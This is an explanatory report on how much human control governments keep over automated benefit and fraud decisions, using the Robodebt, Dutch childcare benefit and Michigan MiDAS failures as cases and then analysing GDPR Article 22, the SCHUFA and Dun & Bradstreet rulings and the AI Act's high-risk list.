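# Human control of automated government decisions in the EU, the United States, China and Central Asia

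## What human control of a government decision means

Public authorities in many countries use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a permit, a visa or a fine. Some systems only do the arithmetic, and an official signs the result. Others issue the decision, and nobody looks at the case unless the person affected complains. Many recent laws require a person to take part in such decisions or have the power to reverse them, while other laws and programmes allow full automation. The term "human control" covers any arrangement that lets an official make, stop or change the decision, so two offices can promise human control and still treat the same applicant quite differently.

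### A housing benefit claim, stage by stage

For example, a tenant with a part-time job applies for housing benefit, a state payment towards rent, six weeks after the deadline because she was in hospital. In this example, the law fixes the payment by a formula based on rent, income, savings and household size, and allows the office to accept a late claim if there is a good reason. The office collects data, establishes the facts, applies the rule, exercises any discretion, issues a decision and, if she objects, hears the objection.

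Software can do almost all of the data collection. A web form gathers what she knows, and automatic queries to tax and payroll registers gather the rest.

Establishing the facts is harder, because records conflict. Her employer reported a different income from the one she declared, and a second name appears on the tenancy. A program can spot the mismatch or estimate how risky the claim looks. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, reports that one in three local councils at one time used such software, under the name risk-based verification, on claims for housing benefit and council tax support. But a risk score only shows the office where to look, and somebody still has to find out whether the second name belongs to a partner or a lodger. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives almost the same example in *Human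 Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says a welfare system should pass a claim to an official when income records contradict the declared income or when hardship is undocumented. It also warns that unless designers build in an explicit mechanism for this handover, the system may continue processing a case that it has no good basis for deciding.

A computer has the clearest advantage over a tired clerk when applying the formula. But the code is based on someone's reading of the law, and a misreading affects every claim, which is one reason people ask to see the code. *The human in the loop*, an article in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, describes O'Brien, a 2022 tribunal case over access to the source code of software that a government department used to calculate rent subsidies for social housing.

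Someone must also decide whether six weeks in hospital is a good reason for the tenant's late application. Software can replace this judgement only with a fixed rule, such as accepting any claim up to eight weeks late with a hospital letter, or with a prediction of what officials would have done in similar cases. Either may give sensible results most of the time, but in both cases no one considers whether this tenant's circumstances call for an exception.

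Issuing the decision is the moment that counts legally, although it is technically trivial, since the system generates a letter and starts or withholds a payment. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The separation is useful here because a machine might predict the outcome and send the letter, while an official decides in between.

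If the tenant objects that the income figure is wrong, a program can rerun the calculation with a corrected number. It can do little if the error is in the code, or in a register that the office treats as authoritative, because the second run will give the same result. Of the six stages, this one and the exercise of discretion are the hardest to hand over to a program.

### Five arrangements and what each does with the claim

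The table sets out the main arrangements. The quoted labels are the ones engineers and lawyers commonly use, though not always consistently.

| Arrangement | What happens to the tenant's claim | If no official does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated decision | The system grants or refuses, and no person judges her case | The decision takes effect |
| Decision support | The system recommends, scores or drafts; an official decides | The claim waits |
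| Prior approval ("human in the loop") | The system prepares a decision; an official must approve it before it takes effect | The claim waits |
| Supervision ("human on the loop") | The system decides; an official monitors it and can step in | The decision takes effect |
| Review on request | A person looks at the decision only after she objects | The decision stands |

The right-hand column matters more than the labels. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that describing a person as "in" or "on" the loop hides a difference in causation. In some arrangements, no decision comes out unless the official contributes. In others, the process runs by itself and the official can divert it. They illustrate this with a standard engineering scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if a human approves, and at the next the human has a limited time to veto before the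 computer acts. That one step could decide whether the tenant pays her rent. If the responsible official is off sick for a week, an approval requirement leaves her waiting, while a veto window lets a wrongful refusal go out.

Supervision also varies greatly in strength. Suppose the system produces refusals overnight and an official checks them in the morning before the letters go out. Baum and Laux would still count this as real-time supervision despite the delay, since the official can stop the claimant's refusal before it takes effect. If an official instead audits last week's refusals every Friday, the audit may improve the software for later claimants, but her refusal has already gone out. Supervisors can also act in advance, for instance by instructing that the system must never refuse a claim that comes with a hospital letter. Baum and Laux include such standing limits as a form of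 control, provided that the people who set them watch the results and revise them.

Review on request differs from all of these because the tenant has to start it. She must learn that she can object, and do so in time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says the reviewer should have the authority and capability to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, including anything she adds. This review could be more careful than that of an official who approves refusals by the hundred, but only people who ask for it receive it.

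### Involvement without control

A human is involved in four of the five arrangements, but that alone does not mean the human can change anything. For example, the public register of algorithms describes Avola, a tool used in decisions on benefits, as decision support that leaves the final say to caseworkers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers and their managers may come to treat the tool's logic as more objective than their own view. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The paper presents a scenario in which Avola's safeguard could fail and lead to a wrongful denial of benefits, but it does not count actual failures.

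From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers had the right to override the result. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when an override was proper, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. This was nominal review, in which a person checks the decision but lacks the time, information or authority to change it.

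Lack of time alone can make human oversight ineffective. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an employee who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, or about 21 pages a minute. The AEPD recommends that organisations examine whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, the training to judge it, freedom from pressure to leave it alone, and the practical means to review it, including information and time. The EDPS draws on a similar list from academic research that also includes the reviewer's intentions, which are harder to audit. A reviewer who is mainly trying to close files may have everything on the AEPD's list and not use it.

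The EDPS concludes that where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the authority using it should presume that the process is automated and put safeguards in place accordingly, however the officials' jobs are described. This seems right as a starting point, since the alternative is to trust the authority's own account.

British experience shows how hard it is to do better than that. In *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities*, Bonner (2023) reported for the ICO on an inquiry that consulted software suppliers, the national benefits ministry and 11 councils. He wrote that he understood there to be meaningful human involvement before any final decision on benefit entitlement, and that the inquiry had found no evidence of harm to claimants. He does not say how often officials disagreed with the software. Three years later, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026)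 still listed meaningful human involvement among the matters on which organisations lack regulatory certainty.

### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

Three kinds of technology do this work, and laws often treat them differently.

The oldest automated systems follow fixed rules written in code. A programmer turns the housing benefit formula into instructions, and the same inputs always give the same result. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the platforms that determine eligibility for benefits in Florida, Texas and California. When those platforms failed, the cause was typically a wrongly coded rule or software that distorted policy, with no statistical learning involved. Even a readable rule may do unintended harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a rule that rejects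 applicants after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which would also reject women on maternity leave.

Scholars disagree on whether such programs count as artificial intelligence. This matters legally because a statute about "AI" may not cover programs that a statute about automated decisions would. The EDPS takes the broad view and includes systems that run on predefined rules.

Statistical models derive their rules from past cases. The British benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), used one for housing benefit and describes it in *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, its guidance for councils last updated in December 2021. Analysts estimated how far each existing award was likely to fall. They multiplied the probability that the claim would end by the amount in payment, then added the probability of a decrease multiplied by its expected size.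 The inputs included the claimant's age, gender, savings, income, tenancy type and number of dependants. Every live claim received a monthly risk score, and DWP flagged the 400,000 highest-scoring claims nationally for a full review, in which council staff rechecked all the details and evidence.

Formally, the model made no decisions about anyone's benefit, but it selected who had to prove their claim again. A claimant who failed to answer the review could lose the benefit, and councils could record that termination as a successful outcome. DWP also measured councils by comparing the reductions they achieved with the reductions it expected. It left out increases, reasoning that undetected reductions were far larger and that a simple measure was better. The people checking the model's selections therefore worked under a measure that rewarded them for finding overpayments.

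The selections were less accurate than promised. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that two in three of the high-risk cases reviewed in the pilot involved a wrong payment amount, compared with one in three over three years of real use. The group campaigns against such profiling, but the figures come from data it obtained from DWP.

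DWP's equations are at least of a type that an expert can inspect. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish such models from opaque ones such as deep neural networks, which leave an official who wants to give the tenant reasons with only an approximation of how the model reached its result.

Language models generate text, and outside companies usually train them for general use. Such a model could read the tenant's hospital letter and draft the reasons for refusing her. The draft might be fluent and persuasive, but Rystrøm and colleagues caution that such explanations need not reflect the actual basis of the decision. As an example of careless use, they cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

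An AI agent, typically a language model with access to other software, does more than draft text. It carries out a series of steps, such as querying the tax register, asking the tenant for a missing document, calculating the award and sending the letter. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to work more like an agent. Telling an official to "approve the decision" is ambiguous when an agent is used, because an early choice, such as which of two income records to use, may settle the outcome well before the official sees anything.

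Evidence about one of these technologies may not apply to another. For example, a tribunal's complaint about opaque scoring may have no bearing on a rent calculator. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 widely cited papers on AI in government and found that many drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

### Rules and judgement, grants and refusals

The nature of the decision matters at least as much as the technology. A decision is rule-bound if the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known, and discretionary if the law leaves the official a choice or judgement. The tenant's claim involves both, because a formula sets the amount but an official must judge whether to accept her late application. A legislature that labels all "housing benefit decisions" as suitable or unsuitable for automation therefore overlooks the different kinds of decision within a single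 claim. A rule-bound decision may also need as much human attention as a discretionary one if the facts are disputed.

Authorities sometimes automate decisions that the law leaves to their discretion. Revenue NSW, which collects fines in the Australian state of New South Wales, had the power to take unpaid fines directly from people's bank accounts, and it used an automated system to do so. The NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies in the state, issued a special report on automated decisions in 2021 after learning of the practice. This is worrying because when the law says that an authority may take the money, somebody is supposed to consider whether it should, for example when the account holds only that week's food budget.

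The other distinction is between adverse and favourable decisions, and it affects who is harmed by a mistake. An adverse decision refuses, reduces or ends something, or imposes a duty or penalty; a favourable one gives the person what they asked for. If software wrongly grants the tenant's claim, the government loses some money, but if it wrongly refuses her, she may lose the flat. In *AllotNet* (2026), a design for allocating humanitarian aid, the system may line up cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". A government could adopt the same rule for benefits.

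A definition of human control would still have to address some difficult cases. An award smaller than the amount claimed is partly a refusal. A claimant who receives a benefit by mistake may have to repay it a year later. A four-month wait for human review also harms a claimant if her landlord won't wait for the rent.

### Why governments automate, and what they have to settle

Governments automate decisions mostly for practical reasons. Benefit offices handle many similar cases, and many of the suppliers that Bonner describes offered councils simple algorithms to cut administrative workload. He also lists lower costs and faster processes among the potential benefits of AI. An office with a backlog, or with fewer staff than last year, has an obvious reason to let software process the easy claims and some reason to let it process the harder ones. Each official whom a law puts back into the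 process reduces the savings. Lawmakers therefore have to settle which decisions need a person, at what point that person should be involved, and what power they should have over the result.

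## Three failures of automated welfare decisions: Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

In the 2010s, welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan demanded money from large numbers of people who did not owe it. The Dutch and Michigan agencies also treated many of them as fraudsters. All three agencies used software for part of the work, and critics of automation cite the cases as warnings. How much it would have helped to require an official to approve every adverse decision, the seemingly obvious remedy, depends on which step went wrong. That step differs between the cases more than the usual account suggests.

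### Robodebt: a year's income spread over fortnights

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefit overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but Robodebt compared those earnings with tax data that covered whole years. It relied heavily on "income averaging", dividing the annual income equally among the fortnights and recalculating the benefit from the result.

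Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year (13 fortnights) and claims no benefit in that time. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Under a simplified version of the real income test, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. She receives 13 × A$600 = A$7,800, which is exactly what the law gives her.

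Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging gives her an income of A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. At that income, her benefit would be A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$150. The calculation shows an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

Compare her with a second claimant who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed for 13 of them and hid her wages.

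| | Casual worker | Steady worker who hid her wages |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Real income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | A$600 | A$150 |
| Real overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

The annual total is correct for both women, but it takes a few payslips to show which of them was honest. Averaging moves the casual worker's wages out of fortnights when she had no benefit to lose and into fortnights when she did. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, explains that students were also badly exposed to this error, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

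The department claimed debts without first checking when people had earned the money, which an official could have done. Instead, people had to prove their innocence, as Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian digital minister, wrote in a commentary. That is hard for a casual worker who no longer has payslips from a café that closed in 2012.

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Of this, the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Australian Prime Minister's statement on the report, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims, but it came from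 a government whose political opponents had run the scheme.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", the broadcaster SBS reported. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable" method became the basis of a government programme. She was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

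Some people did get a human review. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases. Review on request therefore worked for people who used it, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. It stopped raising debts solely on that basis in November 2019, nearly three years after public criticism had become heavy. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. According to the summary published with *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

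### The Australian law that has yet to arrive

Holmes made 57 recommendations, two of which would change how the federal government automates decisions generally. The first was that the government consider legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would also have to publish a plain-language account of how each automated process works. The second was to set up a new body, or expand an existing one, with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the audits would cover fairness, bias and ease of use as well as the technology.

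Progress has been slow. The government at first committed only to "considering" such a body (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). The Attorney-General's Department ran a public consultation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Seven months after it closed, officials said they were still considering the framework (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead the framework's development (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

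On 7 September 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would create Australia's first mandatory statutory framework for automated decisions in government. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a press report on Chaney's website. The Attorney-General's spokesperson said that consultations were continuing. Chaney, who is campaigning for a bill on this issue, also argues that newer tools in aged care and disability support leave officials little room to override the computer.

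### What the Dutch risk model did, and what officials did

Dutch officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud over many years before 2021. The Netherlands had a self-learning system, but it did not make the accusations, and dual nationality was not in the model. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh get these points wrong in their commentary, where they write that "a self-learning system" wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families in 2021, with dual nationality built in as a risk factor.

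The best technical account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits arm of the tax office paid about 583,000 households an allowance towards childcare costs. Software calculated each award from the application and official registers, and once a month it turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions. The authority found no fault with fully automating these decisions, since the law fixed the criteria, the volume was very large, and parents could object and then appeal.

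The risk model worked on a small share of cases before that monthly step. Trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, it scored each new one between 0 and 1 using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. High-scoring applications went to an official, who checked the details, could ask the parent for documents, and then approved or changed the award. The parent might wait for the money during this review. The authority held that the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions did not apply to these cases because an official decided them.

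That official could not see why the model had picked the file. The official could ask for evidence and release the payment, so the check was more than nominal. But someone who receives a file marked as risky, with no reason given, may well keep looking until they find something. In *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International (2021) also criticised the lack of explanation given to parents. When parents asked which information was wrong or missing, the tax authorities often gave no answer.

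The model also discriminated by raising the scores of applicants without Dutch nationality, whichever other nationality they held. A German parent properly registered with a Dutch town therefore scored worse than a Dutch neighbour with the same right to the allowance. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found documents showing that the model used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax office said that its use dated from 2013. A fairer indicator, based on whether the person had a right to the allowance, would have predicted errors better. The authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data.

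Dual nationality came up separately, in investigations of organised fraud. The team that ran them usually investigated a childcare agency and its customers, and it asked for lists of the parents' nationalities, including second ones. Its leads came from the police, the health service and other parts of the tax office. The tax office told the authority that the team sometimes looked up risk scores but never used the model to choose its targets. This claim deserves some caution because in 2017 the same office had denied holding data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it later admitted was incorrect. An employee had also deleted most of the results of the nationality searches.

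The numbers partly support the tax office. Amnesty International says tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused. Officials told the authority that the model's monthly run sent staff the 100 highest-scoring applications, or about 1,200 a year. They also said that in principle staff checked everything scoring above 0.8, so the real total could be higher. But at around 100 applications a month, the model alone could not have led to that many false accusations.

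The repayments demanded after selection ruined families. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the state paid €9,000, and the parents paid only €700 of their €1,000 share. Reducing the allowance in proportion to the €9,700 actually spent would mean reclaiming €270. Under the "all or nothing" approach, the tax office could reclaim the full €9,000. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* reports that an incorrectly filled-in form could have the same effect.

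A parliamentary committee investigated this policy, and the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) blames parliament, the cabinet, officials and the administrative courts. Parliament and the cabinet had passed a rigid law with no hardship clause, which made little allowance for honest mistakes. Officials took action against whole groups of parents, knowing that some were law-abiding. Parents whose conduct they labelled as malice or gross negligence could not get a payment plan. For years, until October 2019, the administrative courts upheld an approach harsher than the law required.

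The committee's remit excluded risk profiles, so it did not discuss the model, and its findings do not rule out that the model contributed. But a later, broader parliamentary inquiry also placed the main blame on law and policy. Its chair, Michiel van Nispen (2024), pointed to the missing hardship clause and to an unclear article of the benefits law that had contributed to the all-or-nothing approach. Most of the responsibility for the affair therefore lies with law and policy rather than with a fully automated system.

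### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Michigan's case comes closest to the popular idea of a machine accusing people by itself. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' statements with their employers' reports and flagged mismatches. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* uses court documents and interviews with lawyers to reconstruct what happened next. MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire through an online mailbox that many had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to answer. They then learned by letter that the agency had charged them with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

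The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency recorded over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and covered claims dating back to 2007.

The state later reviewed the findings in two batches. The figures for the fully automated batch come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The figures for the batch with some staff involvement come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

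| | Fully automated findings | Findings with some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 of about 28,000, by May 2017 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

The figures do not show that putting a person in the process halved the error rate. The cases were not assigned at random, so those that reached an employee may have differed from the start. The second review was only half finished, and "some level of staff involvement", the agency's own phrase, could mean a careful investigation or a few keystrokes. A reversal also does not prove that the claimant was innocent. Many cases in the second batch were reversed because the agency lacked proper evidence and the employer had not supplied any.

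In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Averaging his $6,500 over the quarter gives $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of his claim. This is essentially the Robodebt error, but here staff had handled the cases, and employees who follow the agency's method will repeat its mistake. The federal labour department later disallowed the practice.

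Another figure covers only people who appealed. A state audit in 2016 found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports. Many people never had a fair chance to appeal, because the auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified the accused, who then missed the deadline.

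The agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 residents through fully automated findings. University of Michigan (2024) puts the number wrongly accused at approximately 40,000, but this matches the state's count of everyone whose case it was reviewing, including people whose fraud findings it later confirmed. A $20 million settlement followed in 2024, nearly nine years after the automatic findings ended.

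The agency had stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. Michigan then passed a law that forbids the agency from finding fraud without human verification, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### What an official's approval would have changed

Michigan's law addresses the state's failure reasonably well. Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, but a mismatch between two databases may only show that an employer typed the wrong date. A person can find that out by telephoning the claimant. In 15% of the reversals in the second batch, the agency changed its finding after reaching the claimant and getting new information. But verification needs a correct method and a notice that people receive, or the official will approve averaged wages as MiDAS did.

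In Australia the same law would probably have achieved less. Officials approving each averaged debt would have issued unlawful debts more slowly, so fewer people would have received one before the courts intervened. To prevent them altogether, officials would have needed permission to ask for payslips and to drop the debt when there were none. The department also needed somebody with the power to stop the scheme when lawyers questioned it or the tribunal rejected its method. Holmes's proposed audit body comes closer to this than requiring an official to approve each debt would, provided that it can suspend a system as well as report on it.

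Officials already reviewed the files of Dutch parents whom the model selected. Requiring human approval would not have changed the all-or-nothing policy or given officials a hardship clause to apply. Banning nationality from the model and telling staff why it had selected a file were both necessary, but a family told to repay €9,000 because of a €300 shortfall also needed a law that allowed proportionate repayment and a court willing to require it.

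## European Union law: the GDPR and the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement. It binds almost every public office in the EU, and the Dutch data protection authority had to apply it when examining the childcare benefit system. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for those who make and use certain AI systems. The GDPR focuses on the person a decision affects, while the AI Act treats the system as a product that has to be safe. Together, the two laws allow a government to fully automate a refusal, but only under certain conditions.

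### The elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives everyone "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The Court held that Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

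The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to cover measures as well as formal acts. In public administration, the effect of a decision is usually easy to show. Refusing or granting housing benefit has legal effects because it determines what the state owes the tenant, and the GDPR's wording does not distinguish between favourable and adverse decisions.

The phrase "based solely" causes more trouble. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, calls it a long-standing concern. An authority could try to escape the rule by having an official click "approve" on every refusal. SCHUFA did not settle how much the official has to do. Nobody in the case disputed that the scoring was automated profiling, and the Court dealt with the condition in one paragraph. The EDPS would presume that a process is automated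 when officials rely heavily on the system, but that presumption does not bind national courts.

Article 22 applies whether or not the software counts as AI. It covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that it applies to a simple benefit formula as well as a statistical model. This reading is open to some dispute, because a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and an authority might argue that multiplying rent by a percentage does not do that.

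The Court of Justice held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, even though its text speaks of a "right". An authority can therefore breach it even if the tenant never invokes it. This matters because many of the people accused through Michigan's system never learned in time that they could object.

### How a national law can permit full automation

Under the exceptions in Article 22(2), an organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefit office has no contract with the tenant, and her consent would mean little if refusing meant going without help with the rent. Governments therefore mostly need the exception for authorisation by law, in Article 22(2)(b). Germany, France, Sweden and Finland have each used it differently.

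Article 22(3) guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision, but only under the contract and consent exceptions. Read alone, that text would let a parliament authorise fully automated refusals with safeguards that involve no human. In SCHUFA, however, the Court relied on the recital to say that a national law under Article 22(2)(b) must include at least those three rights. It said the law must also require appropriate statistical methods, measures to correct inaccuracies and reduce errors, data security, and protection against discrimination. These remarks do not appear in the Court's formal answer to the German court, so a government has some room to contest them, but a national judge would need a good reason to ignore them.

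This minimum entitles the tenant to have a person review the refusal on request, but Article 22 does not require that review before the refusal takes effect.

Her late claim raises a further problem because her hospital letter contains health data, a special category that the GDPR protects more strictly. Article 22(4) bars automated decisions based on such data unless she has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. A general statute that lets an office automate housing benefit may therefore allow automated decisions based on her rent and income but not on her letter.

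A national law that authorises automated decisions also cannot set aside the rest of the GDPR. The Court of Justice held that automated processing under such a law must still have a lawful basis and respect the basic principles of data protection, including accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary. But legislatures have more freedom with public authorities than with credit agencies. The GDPR allows them to write specific rules for processing that serves a legal obligation or a public task, but not for processing that serves a company's contracts or commercial interests. The recital lists the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions.

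### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. The company gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, because customers such as the lender chose whether to make a contract.

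If that argument had succeeded, OQ could not have obtained the explanation that comes with an automated decision. The agency would not have owed her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary published a week after the judgment, notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

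The case concerned a credit agency and banks, but public bodies often divide work in the same way. Suppose a tax office calculates a fraud score for every benefit claim and sends it to a town council. If the council refuses 970 of the 1,000 highest-scoring claims, mostly on the day the score arrives, the situation looks much like SCHUFA. The tax office would then be making automated decisions and would need a law that authorises them. If council staff instead ask for payslips, talk to the claimants and refuse 300, the score has mainly determined whom they questioned.

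The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, because officials may agree with a score without considering anything else or after checking it and finding it correct. To show that its officials check the scores, an authority would need records of what they examined and how often they departed from the score.

The law is less clear when one authority both calculates the score and makes the decision. The Court stressed that SCHUFA involved three parties and that a narrow reading would leave a gap in protection between them, whereas a single office holds both the score and the file. Still, a score can determine the outcome just as completely when the analyst and the deciding official work in the same office. Poland's profiling of jobseekers would be hard to defend today as a process in which people decided, because officials' power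 to override the result was largely nominal.

Before SCHUFA, the Dutch authority found that officials, not the risk model, decided the selected childcare claims. That finding probably still holds for the awards, but a parent could now argue that the score was itself a decision, because it could leave her without the money while she waited for the check.

Governments also have to check what their statutes authorise. German law regulated the *use* of credit scores, and the referring court doubted that this covered their *production*. The Court of Justice left that question to the national court, but said that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition. A statute that only lets officials "take risk scores into account" might not provide that basis if the scores themselves count as decisions.

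### The explanation a person can demand

In the next important case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman called CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company that made the assessment to explain the logic involved, and a federal court agreed that the company had failed to do so. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, declined to on the ground that the company had told CK enough, even though the information she had received suggested that her credit was very good.

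In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to an automated decision have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced in their case. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied, in a form the person can follow. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step meets this standard. The Court suggested that for profiling it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

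A benefit office could fairly easily give the tenant this kind of explanation: "Your employer reported €400 a month more than you declared. If the two figures had matched, the system would have paid your claim." She would then know which figure to dispute, and a separate right of access lets her see the data. Such an explanation could also reveal a bad criterion. If the Dutch tax office had told a German mother that her risk score would have been lower with a Dutch passport, she could have seen the problem without an expert's help. This works only if the office also varies the factors that might embarrass it, and a person who suspects it hasn't may need a regulator to check.

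Public authorities often buy their software, and suppliers keep their methods secret. The Court of Justice did not accept trade secrecy as a general reason for refusing an explanation, and it ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access when it would compromise trade secrets. An organisation that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in that case. A public authority can do this only if it can get the information from its supplier, so it would be wise to secure that access in the purchase contract.

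The right applies only to automated decisions in the sense of Article 22, so an authority that persuades a court that its official really made the decision also avoids the duty to explain the software's logic under this provision. The AI Act partly fills that gap.

### Which public uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, but those most relevant to government decisions are listed by purpose in Annex III. The list covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers systems that help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and various uses in education, policing, emergency dispatch and the courts.

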